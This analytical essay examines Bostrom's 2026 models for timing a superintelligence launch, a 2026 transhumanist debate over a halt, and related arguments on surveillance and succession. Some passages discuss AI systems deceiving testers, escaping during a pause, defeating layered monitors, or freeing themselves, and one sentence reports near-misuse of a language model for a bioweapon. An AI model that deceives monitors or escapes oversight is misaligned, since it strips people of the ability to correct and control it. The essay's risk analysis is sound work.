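In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, they have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between world life expectancy and the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 percent.

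The result depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it only raised people's remaining years from 40 to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

At a constant annual death rate *m*, people live another 1/*m* years on average. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the death rates before and after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. In general, launching is better when *x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀). If superintelligence also made life twice as good, the limit on *x* would rise from 97 to 98.6 percent in the 1,400-year case, and from 33 to 67 percent in the 60-year case.

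The formula gives a failed launch a value of zero because it assumes everyone dies. A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper pointed out that failure could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the limit would fall from 97 percent to just under 49 percent. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, so people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

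### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the proportion is 10 percent, a risk of 50 percent falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. Meanwhile, people in the model die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year.

If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to launch is (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years from now, or immediately if that number is negative. This means waiting until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). When research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19 percent, however high it started. When research removes half the risk each year, they should wait until it reaches about 3 percent. When research removes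 only 1 percent of the risk each year, they should launch at 69 percent, because many people would die during a longer wait while the risk fell only slightly.

Bostrom's 2014 comparison had the same structure but left out ordinary deaths, and counting them makes waiting much harder to justify. If the launch risk is 20 percent, a year's wait has to lower it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is about 25 times the reduction needed when the only other danger is a 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe.

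Bostrom then changes how much the extra years are worth. Some people care less about a benefit the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, and the limit on acceptable risk, if the choice is to launch now or never, falls from 97 to about 44 percent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to about 72 percent.

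He also allows for diminishing returns, since ten extra years may matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. He represents this with a concave utility function, *u*(*x*) = *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where *x* is the amount of life and a higher γ means more caution. Using γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics, lowers the limit to about 61 percent.

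The table shows the best delay for different starting risks. Each of the last two rows adds an assumption to the row above it.

| Assumptions | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls 1% a year | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| Risk falls 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Risk falls 10% a year | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
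| Risk falls 10% a year, 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Diminishing returns as well | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years instead of 31.4, apparently a misprint. A commenter who rebuilt the model got 31.4, which agrees with the formula.) Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research reduces the risk quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it barely reduces the risk, waiting longer gains little.

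The allowance for diminishing returns is small. Someone with γ = 0.26 would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Bostrom says few people would accept a 50 percent chance on those terms, and I suspect few would accept 40 percent either.

The model's constant death rate matters more. It has 2.5 percent of people dying each year, but at 170,000 deaths a day the actual figure is about 0.8 percent. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so the model overstates how many would die during a short wait by about threefold. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, using 0.8 percent in the formula lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Someone facing a 20 percent risk should then wait about eleven years instead of eight months. The right wait is slightly shorter than eleven years, because the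 death rate would rise as today's population aged. So a delay of a decade can be sensible even for people who care only about those now alive.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk almost in half, and the next five would cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80 percent.

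If research goes fastest once the system exists, that is a reason to build it early. If AGI would normally be ten years away and the risk is 20 percent, the best plan in this model is to get AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years before launch, which brings the launch forward by 8.7 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

MIRI's draft treaty would instead stop development long before anyone had such a system. The two plans differ partly because in Bostrom's model a catastrophe can happen only at launch. If the system could escape or deceive its testers during the pause, or if somebody could steal it, building it early would be less attractive. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to do much for alignment research would already be dangerous. Bostrom's plan also requires developers to pause after building the system, with competitors close behind, and he puts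 the leading developer's advantage at a few months.

He also considers safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. Developers would launch sooner if the system kept passing and later if it kept failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The delay is conditional, as Ord's moratorium would be, but allowing launch at a risk of around 20 percent is far more lenient than anything Ord has in mind.

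Better medicine would reduce the harm that waiting does to people alive today. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, even without AGI, waiting 50 years for safer AI would harm them about as much as waiting ten years does now. Supporters of a halt therefore have a good reason to fund research on ageing. On the forum, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or brain preservation would justify a longer delay, though he noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for preservation. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair because he assumes in his main tables that there won't be one.

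### The old, the young and the worse off

The best launch date also depends on age. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, then under the formula someone who expects to live 10 more years should accept a launch at a risk of 48 percent, while someone who expects to live 60 more should wait until the risk is 13 percent. Bostrom says the poor and the miserable should also prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

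Many people think policy should give extra weight to those who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. One could object that the old have already had their share of life. He replies with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without treatment, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let its recipient live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely from having lived for less time.

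Another objection is that a human life is complete after about seventy years. On this view superintelligence has less to offer, and a failed launch could take from young people the years that matter most, so the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom thinks people believe this mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which a superintelligence could relieve. Even now, most old people don't seem to think their lives are complete. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

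Yudkowsky made the same point when he asked at what age life stops being good. The idea of a full cup resembles Kass's respect for the human life cycle. A bioconservative who accepts this idea has a reason to be patient about superintelligence, though most transhumanists would reject that reason.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or work in secret. An exemption for national security would shift AI towards the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less democratic oversight. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would restrict chips and research as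 well. But Bostrom also fears that enforcing a pause would push the world towards totalitarianism, and stricter controls would make that more likely.

He looks most favourably on a pause by a single leading developer, which would use some of its lead to take precautions and resume when a competitor caught up. He thinks a worldwide ban is more likely to become permanent, because development would have stopped everywhere. A more limited agreement might avoid some of these dangers. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

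If Bostrom's model recommends a three-year delay today, it will recommend two years next year, because a year of research will have lowered the risk. A forum commenter mistakenly thought it would recommend three years again, and so postpone the launch forever, because the people alive next year will still have about 40 years left. But Bostrom describes two ways in which real people could keep putting it off. They might say "not today" each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who won't get into cold water. Or the people in charge might always be healthy and not very old, so that each new group had its own reasons to wait. MIRI's two-member council seems vulnerable to both, since it would have no fixed date for lifting the ban.

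### Objections to counting only the living

Bostrom says he is considering only existing people, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause". In Häggström's view, it lets Bostrom answer critics of the reckless advice by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström still holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and leaving future generations for later. Replying to a similar criticism on the forum, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to study one part at a time. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

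Philosophers often work this way, and Bostrom had spent years studying the impersonal view. But he sometimes omits the qualification when he needs it. In his conclusion he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, although surgery on one patient does not put her descendants' existence at risk.

The model counts healthy years, which leaves out much of what living people want. Jan Kulveit, one of the forum critics, observed that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks the wish for the world to continue belongs in the impersonal analysis he set aside. I find this second answer unconvincing, because a living person can want humanity to survive, and extinction would frustrate that wish.

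Even a modest concern for future generations can make people willing to wait much longer. One commenter adjusted Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch from about 19 to about 6 percent.

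Another critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned like this. Under the simple model, a medieval king should have risked everyone's life on an elixir with a 3 percent chance of giving them all 1,400 years. If the gamble had failed, we would never have existed. Bostrom replied that voters and governments don't give much weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, and that they often leave debts to the next generation. That is true, but most governments would still consider human extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, and the person-affecting view cannot easily explain why.

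Another objection is based on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Under the simple model, it would then be acceptable to kill 96 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. A critic argued that this would be monstrous, but better for future generations than a 96 percent chance that everyone dies, since the survivors could have children. Bostrom answered that he never meant the simple model to show which risks are acceptable, and that it ignores how fairly people share the benefits. He also sees a moral difference between killing people chosen at random and allowing technology to progress. Both replies are reasonable, but in making them Bostrom concedes that life expectancy alone cannot settle whether to launch.

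Häggström's most serious complaint is that superintelligence could be built without most people's consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. A heart patient can decide for herself whether to risk surgery, whereas launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including those who had refused. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom said that one can analyse the consequences without deciding who should make the choice, and that the actual decision will probably not be made in the most legitimate way. His reply defends doing the analysis, but it doesn't show that anyone has the right to act on it.

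Consent matters even more because people disagree about the value of what superintelligence might offer. One commenter pointed out that many religious and conservative people do not want biological immortality and are repelled by the prospect of such a changed society. For them, superintelligence might offer 20 extra years worth having, or none, so the 97 percent limit would not apply.

### Whether Bostrom changed his mind

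Bostrom's 2026 paper mostly shifts the question from what is best for future generations to what is best for people alive today. *Astronomical Waste* already claims that someone who cares about existing people should put more weight on speed, and the 2026 paper adds numbers to that claim. The later paper doesn't contradict the earlier argument about future generations, and a footnote cites that argument's conclusion that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view.

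Bostrom's emphasis has changed, though. He had planned to cover the impersonal view in the 2026 paper as well, but left it for future work "which might never get done". Häggström was shocked to see this from a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. In the working paper on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version this only "becomes plausible", so it is hard to tell how confident he is. In the forum discussion, he mentioned the risk that humanity never builds superintelligence at all, which is consistent with his 2002 view that a permanent halt to technology would be a disaster.

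### The hope for a long life

Transhumanists cannot easily dismiss the 2026 argument, because it relies on their own belief that death from ageing is a great harm that technology could end. The transhumanist philosopher Max More opposes a halt because of deaths from ageing.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept Bostrom's method and still want a long halt, because they think disaster is almost certain. At a starting risk of 99 percent, the best delay in his basic model is about 16 years if research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, and about 36 years if it removes 1 percent. Under the same model, people should never launch if research doesn't reduce the risk at all. A halt of 20 or 30 years while enhanced children grow up falls within that range. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom mainly about the size of the risk and how quickly anyone could reduce it.

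A transhumanist who puts the risk at only 10 percent needs a different argument for a halt lasting decades. The simplest is that future people matter too, since even a little concern for them can justify a much longer wait. Ord argues that nobody has the right to impose the gamble on everyone else. Accepting either argument would mean asking some people who are now old or ill to give up their best chance of a much longer life. Kass could tell them that a natural lifespan is enough, but a transhumanist would have to admit that they were losing something of enormous value.

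## The 2026 debate among transhumanists over a halt

On 9 January 2026, the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ hosted an online debate among four old friends about whether anyone should build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt. Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, opposed one. Anders Sandberg thought several imperfect safeguards might be enough, and the futurist Natasha Vita-More wanted people and machines to adapt to each other. All four had been active on the Extropians' mailing list around the turn of the century, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a firmly pro-AI writer, describes them returning to the questions they had discussed there. Vita-More's *AI and Human Change* (2025) had announced the event as an alternative to a debate between total prohibition and unquestioned acceleration, and none of Yudkowsky's three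 opponents defended unquestioned acceleration.

### The proactionary principle

To judge a halt, More uses a rule he worked out after an Extropy Institute conference in 2004. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he offers it as a replacement for the precautionary principle, which many environmental treaties contain. Of its several versions, More quotes one from 1999. Under that version, when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

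More complains that people who follow this rule count the harm a technology might do but ignore the harm of going without it. He argues that if people had applied it widely in the past, they would never have had chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. His own rule puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. They must count the benefits people would lose and treat natural dangers as seriously as technological ones. They may propose a restriction only if the harm is reasonably likely and severe, and the restriction must be proportionate to it.

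The rule therefore allows some bans. In a revised version he posted to the Extropians' list, More (2005) added that decision makers should set a trigger for revisiting a decision once conditions may have changed. A halt to AI could satisfy him on that point if it set a date for reconsidering the ban, which MIRI's draft treaty does not do.

It is hard to say what More's rule implies about superintelligence. He gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones and discounts a harm only to the extent that people could adapt to it, and nobody could adapt to extinction. But he also ranks proven threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, and ageing already kills people, whereas no superintelligence exists.

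The futurist David Wood thinks trial and error suits some dangers and not others. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, says it works well for harm, which stays local and teaches people something, but not for ruin, which is global and from which nobody learns. Max More replied under Wood's post that he had never opposed caution. He wanted courts to hold the makers and users of AI liable for damage, with product recalls and insurance. He did not want a central department of AI, because he thinks industries capture such agencies and the agencies' own incentives lead them to block useful work, and he gave American nuclear regulation as an example.

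Liability is a sensible remedy when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but it does much less to prevent extinction. A company cannot lose more than it owns, and no court would be left to award damages after a catastrophe on that scale.

### Ageing and authoritarian power

In January, More made two main objections to a halt. The first was that everyone is dying of ageing and AI might prevent it, so advocates of a halt must count the people who would die while waiting, as Bostrom did in his 2026 paper. Yudkowsky usually answers that a superintelligence would kill those people too.

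More's second objection was that only a global authoritarian regime could really stop AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. Max Hodak, who also has an interest in enhancement through his company's work on brain implants, made a similar argument that November in an exchange with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and called for a pause. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports Hodak saying that a ban on training AI would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

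Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about countries that cheated. He described an agreement between the United States and China that nobody would build superintelligence. If North Korea broke it, the two countries would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they would fear AI more than North Korea's nuclear weapons. According to Mindplex, he would call the outcome a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

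This plan is violent, but it is not a world dictatorship. It needs two governments to agree about one technology, and both could leave their citizens' lives much as they are. Sandberg found it more realistic than it sounds, because treaties and the dull documents that accompany them greatly influence how states behave. But he doubted that AI could be monitored as easily as nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants so large that they are easy to watch, while AI keeps getting more efficient and needing less hardware.

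More's objection therefore gets stronger the longer a halt lasts. As long as training a dangerous system takes a huge data centre, inspectors can enforce a ban by visiting data centres, but if a few home computers were enough, they would have to visit homes. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft are meant to stop the computing requirement from falling that far. The restrictions fall far short of totalitarianism, but they are still a lot to ask of people who joined a movement for free inquiry.

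### Vita-More's bargain and Sandberg's layers

Vita-More wants what she calls bilateral alignment, in which people give some weight to an AI's preferences and ask it to respect theirs. She argued that an AI may have a moral claim on us simply because it expresses preferences, whether or not it is conscious. She also drew an analogy with human relationships, which she said last only if each side leaves something for the other, because people stop trading with someone who takes every last dime in each bargain.

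Her Human+ AI Project also objects to Yudkowsky's examples, the best known of which is an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips. The project argues that this example assumes rigid goals, leaves out the oversight and feedback that shape real systems, and presents a possibility as a certainty.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, would treat you just as an AI with one goal would. He said that Bill Gates, for example, wants many things but is not going to give you a billion dollars. Yudkowsky is right that having many goals does not make an AI friendly. But his reply does not answer Vita-More's point about oversight, which concerns what people do to the system rather than how many goals it has.

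Her trading argument has a different weakness. It assumes that a superintelligence would still need something from us. Mindplex adds that AIs treated as slaves would find ways to free themselves. That could well be true, but it is at least as good a reason not to build them.

Sandberg doubts that anyone could prove a complex AI safe, but he does not think proof is necessary. He prefers safety engineers' Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is like a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. If five safeguards each stopped nine failures out of ten, and they failed independently, only one in 100,000 would get through.

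Yudkowsky would dispute that the layers fail independently. A superintelligence might look for the holes, and whatever let it deceive one monitor might let it deceive them all. If it could defeat every layer at once in one case out of a hundred, the overall chance of failure would be at least 1 percent, however many layers people added. Sandberg conceded that layered defenses will fail eventually and said that the practical question was whether people could build enough of them. He said that nuclear weapons need central control, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check without it, and he placed AI somewhere between the two.

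He considers people misusing AI a more concrete danger than a superintelligence with goals of its own. He told the others that he had come close to making a bioweapon with a language model's help, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording. Layers of safeguards work better against misuse than against a superintelligence, because a careless or malicious person is much less likely to get past all of them.

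Sandberg also pointed out that natural selection lost control of humans. It favoured whatever spread our genes, but it produced creatures who write music and use contraception. He suggested that AI might also turn out richer than its makers intended. Yudkowsky replied that nature is horrifying as well as wonderful, and that he would not bet on a blind process. The analogy is not very comforting, since with AI we would be in the position of the process that lost control.

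Sandberg and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on copying human brains into computers, which Sandberg has long championed. Yudkowsky imagined copying a hundred extremely paranoid people, who would modify one member of the group, watch what happened and proceed from there. He liked this for the same reason that he wants to enhance humans first.

### Whether they differ only in their predictions

Stellar Moments quotes Yudkowsky telling the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". There is plenty of evidence that their predictions differed. More did not see why AIs with different designs and training should all turn against people. Yudkowsky thinks that what he calls black box methods, whose results nobody can inspect, will all lead to much the same disaster, and he has come to doubt more transparent methods too. More also argued that language models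 were running out of training data and had done nothing really new. That argument now looks weak, since AI abilities kept rising quickly throughout 2026.

More's earlier writing shows how such different forecasts can arise. In a 2023 essay, he borrowed a list of eight conditions that would supposedly all have to hold for AI to destroy us, such as AI being deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. Multiplying eight probabilities gives a small number unless each is very high. At 50 percent each, the product is 0.4 percent, but at 90 percent each, it is 43 percent. Wood objected that there are many separate routes to catastrophe, so their probabilities should be added. Four independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a total risk of about 19 percent. Multiplying also gives too low a figure if the eight conditions tend to occur together, as they might, since a deceptive AI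 that improves itself would be hard to control. More admitted that the multiplying had made him uneasy, but he still thought that a list of obstacles was mostly the right way to assess the specific scenario of AI doom.

His rule suggests that he would accept a halt if he came to share Yudkowsky's forecast, because near-certain extinction is as probable and severe as a harm can be. His objection about ageing would no longer apply, since a superintelligence would not save anybody. He would still fear tyranny, and would have to weigh that fear against extinction.

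Suppose a halt would prevent extinction but might lead to a permanent world tyranny, while developing AI would lead to either extinction or a free future. Let a free future be worth 1, extinction 0 and tyranny *v*. If *p* is the chance of extinction without a halt and *s* is the chance that a halt ends in tyranny, the halt is better when *p* is greater than *s*(1 − *v*). The table gives the highest chance of tyranny that would be worth accepting.

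| Chance of extinction without a halt | Tyranny is half as good as freedom | Tyranny is no better than extinction | Tyranny is as bad as freedom is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Any | 95% | 48% |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should support the halt unless tyranny is both very likely and very bad. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent and thinks tyranny quite likely should oppose the halt, whichever outcome they consider worse. Yudkowsky is therefore mostly right that his quarrel with More is about predictions, especially since the chance of tyranny is also a prediction.

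Values matter more for people whose estimates fall in the middle. If extinction has a 30 percent chance and tyranny a 25 percent chance, two people who agree on both numbers could still disagree about the halt because one hates tyranny more. They could also disagree about what to do when nobody can settle the numbers. More would leave developers free until someone shows that a restriction is necessary, while Yudkowsky would stop them until someone shows that they can proceed safely. Neither man bases this position on a forecast, and More bases his at least partly on the value he puts on liberty.

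### Whether a pause would leave one AI in charge

Mark Miller, a computer scientist at the Foresight Institute, debated Yudkowsky for four hours in 2025. The organisers' description, included in Lifeboat's *ASI Risks*, says the two have similar long-term goals but reach opposite conclusions. Miller argued that a pause would make a singleton, a single superintelligence with no rivals, more likely, and he regards that as the greatest danger. He would rather spread power among many people and systems, keep human institutions going as AI develops and run AI on software with proven security.

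A pause could have the effect he fears. To enforce it, a few governments would have to control the world's advanced chips. When they lifted the pause, only they could build a superintelligence, and they might well build one together, as MIRI's draft suggests. If that system were faulty, or obeyed only its owners, nothing else would be strong enough to oppose it.

*williamkiely's shortform* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, imagining a ten-year moratorium during which chips and data centres keep improving. By the end, in his scenario, a teenager in a garage would have as much computing power as a data centre has now, and the world would be at the mercy of "random actors" instead of a few leaders who know each other.

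Which of them is right depends on what the halt covers. Hassabis has the better argument if it stops only training, because hardware still spreads, but Miller does if it also restricts chips, as MIRI wants. A halt designed to prevent one of these outcomes makes the other more likely, so its advocates have to decide which they would rather risk. Yudkowsky's choice is clear, because he does not think many superintelligences would be any safer for us than one. They could make agreements with each other that leave humans out. Miller's position is stronger if AI improves slowly enough for people to keep adjusting the institutions that hold it in check.

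### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom has asked more directly than anyone in the January debate how bad a catastrophe would have to be to justify worldwide control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning good for us, and some have been grey. He asks what would happen if we drew a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

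His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Some people would use it out of hatred, madness or curiosity, and they would keep destroying cities until governments controlled everyone's access to these ordinary materials. He says it was only luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

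The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition lasts as long as governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, countries cannot reliably solve problems together, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy everything. Devastation here means at least 15 percent of people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

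Bostrom shows why changing people's motives, which transhumanists might prefer to new policing, would achieve little against a weapon that anyone can make. Suppose the number of willing killers it takes to devastate the world could be anything from one to 100,000, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely. Halving the number of such people would help only if the number needed fell between the old total and the new one, which has about a 6 percent chance of being true. Bostrom suggests that halving would reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

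He concludes that only two remedies would work in general: extremely effective policing within countries and strong government above them. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, while software watches for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He does not recommend this system. He says the hypothesis gives us a reason to want such powers, and a stronger one the more likely the hypothesis is, but he does not judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers. One danger is that a bad ideology could capture a world government, with no rival left to show that people could live differently. In an early reply, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way (Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*) and pointed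 to the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

A race to build superintelligence resembles another case in the same paper, based on the Manhattan Project. In 1942, the project's scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, but they calculated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 percent chance and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. An agreement that both sides could check would remove that fear without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

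On this analysis, worldwide control of AI is easiest to justify while only a few organisations can build the dangerous systems, because the control can then be narrow. If anyone could build a superintelligence at home, Bostrom's argument for monitoring everyone would apply, and so would nearly all of More's objections to it.

### Enforcement and the freedom to enhance

Morphological freedom, the right to change one's own body, does not cover training a superintelligence any more than it covers making a virus. Someone who defends enhancement can therefore support data centre inspections, a register of advanced chips and penalties for developers without contradicting themselves.

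Transhumanists should be much more worried about surveillance of people. Bostrom warns that constant surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on people with unusual ways of life, and transhumanists are a small minority whose plans many others find repugnant. Cameras that could detect someone assembling a bomb could also detect someone injecting a home-made gene therapy. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only what nearly everyone strongly condemns, but the officials running the system could go further, and many countries already forbid editing embryos. Transhumanists who accepted such a system would be free to use enhancements only as long as the authorities allowed it.

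Bostrom points out that a surveillance system would take years to build, so a government that waited for a clear emergency would be too late. He considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would make oppression more likely. A government could also keep a register of chips in reserve, with much less danger, because it would record where machines are rather than what people do.

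Leaving developers free, as More prefers, also puts liberty at risk. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. After a serious AI disaster, people might likewise demand controls far harsher than anything in MIRI's draft. If More thought such a disaster likely, he would have a reason to accept narrow limits on AI now to protect the freedom he values.

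## The objection that the warning serves a plan to replace humanity

Max More thinks Yudkowsky and Soares would forbid too much, while the American philosopher Émile Torres thinks they would lift a ban that should stay. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published in Truthdig in October 2025, Torres agrees that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that governments should stop companies from building one. But Torres objects that they want superintelligence built later, and that the future they hope it will bring would also end with our species gone.

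### Terminal and final extinction

Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. If everyone died next year, the extinction would be final, but if people created posthumans before dying out, it would only be terminal.

Torres thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, because they count posthumans as part of "humanity". Torres's argument depends on this claim. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a machine to kill everyone next year, but if they would accept the end of *Homo sapiens* as long as suitable successors survived, Torres can argue that an uncontrollable superintelligence and a controllable one lead to the same result for our species.

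Some transhumanists do use the words in this way. *The penalty of Adams* (2026), by the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, defends transhumanism against two recent books. Ćirković writes that humanity's disappearance should mean vanishing without trace, not its transformation into something "different and better".

However, neither term takes account of how the species ends:

| Future | Is anyone killed? | Terminal extinction | Final extinction |
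|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI kills everyone and leaves nothing conscious behind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone kills everyone to make way for happy superintelligences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Over many generations, everyone chooses to become posthuman | No | Yes | No |
| Some people become posthuman and others stay as they are | No | No | No |

In Torres's terms, the second and third futures belong to the same class, though one is mass murder and the other harms nobody against their will. The seriousness of the charge therefore depends on which of these futures Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

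### What Yudkowsky said about successors

Torres's longest quotation comes from Yudkowsky's 2023 question session for a cryptocurrency podcast. A host asked him to imagine that people were still alive in a hundred years, living alongside a superintelligence, and to explain how that had happened. Yudkowsky rejected the idea of coexistence. He predicted that someone would have solved alignment, and that if any humans were alive, the superintelligences would be "quite nice to them".

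He then wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared doing so to deliberately having "a very crippled child". He pictured a happy future of "beings of light having lots of fun" in computers powered by the Sun. He added that people would perhaps have enough sentiment to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park.

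Torres quotes most of this accurately, including Yudkowsky's comment that he could see the case for letting an existing person choose eternal youth without brain upgrades. But Torres leaves out the prediction that superintelligences would treat humans well, and a sentence in which Yudkowsky says he has friends who strongly disagree with him about whether humans should stay in their present form. According to Torres, Yudkowsky said that everyone in AI safety had always been fighting for this future. Yudkowsky said that maybe not literally everyone had, but "the whole old crew" had. Torres also treats the park as a callous plan for getting rid of us, though Yudkowsky seems to have meant it as a way of sparing the Earth out of affection and said nothing about killing anyone.

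The context makes Yudkowsky's remarks less sinister, but they should still worry someone who wants to remain an ordinary human on Earth. He did not say where the cleared humans would go or whether they could refuse. If people acted on his doubt about having human children, the species could also end without violence. If everyone who declined brain upgrades received eternal youth but had no children, nobody would replace those who died. At the death rate of 0.07 percent a year that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, half of them would be gone in about a thousand years.

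Yudkowsky made another of the remarks to Daniel Faggella, who interviewed him for *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an episode of The Trajectory. The podcast's stated aim is to work out how people should define and create "a worthy successor" to humanity. In Torres's quotation, Yudkowsky imagines that sacrificing all of humanity is the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that care about each other, are aware of the world and have fun. He says that he "would ultimately make that trade-off", but that it is not the one we face. Torres reports the disclaimer, then adds that Yudkowsky would make the trade "happily", which Yudkowsky did not say.

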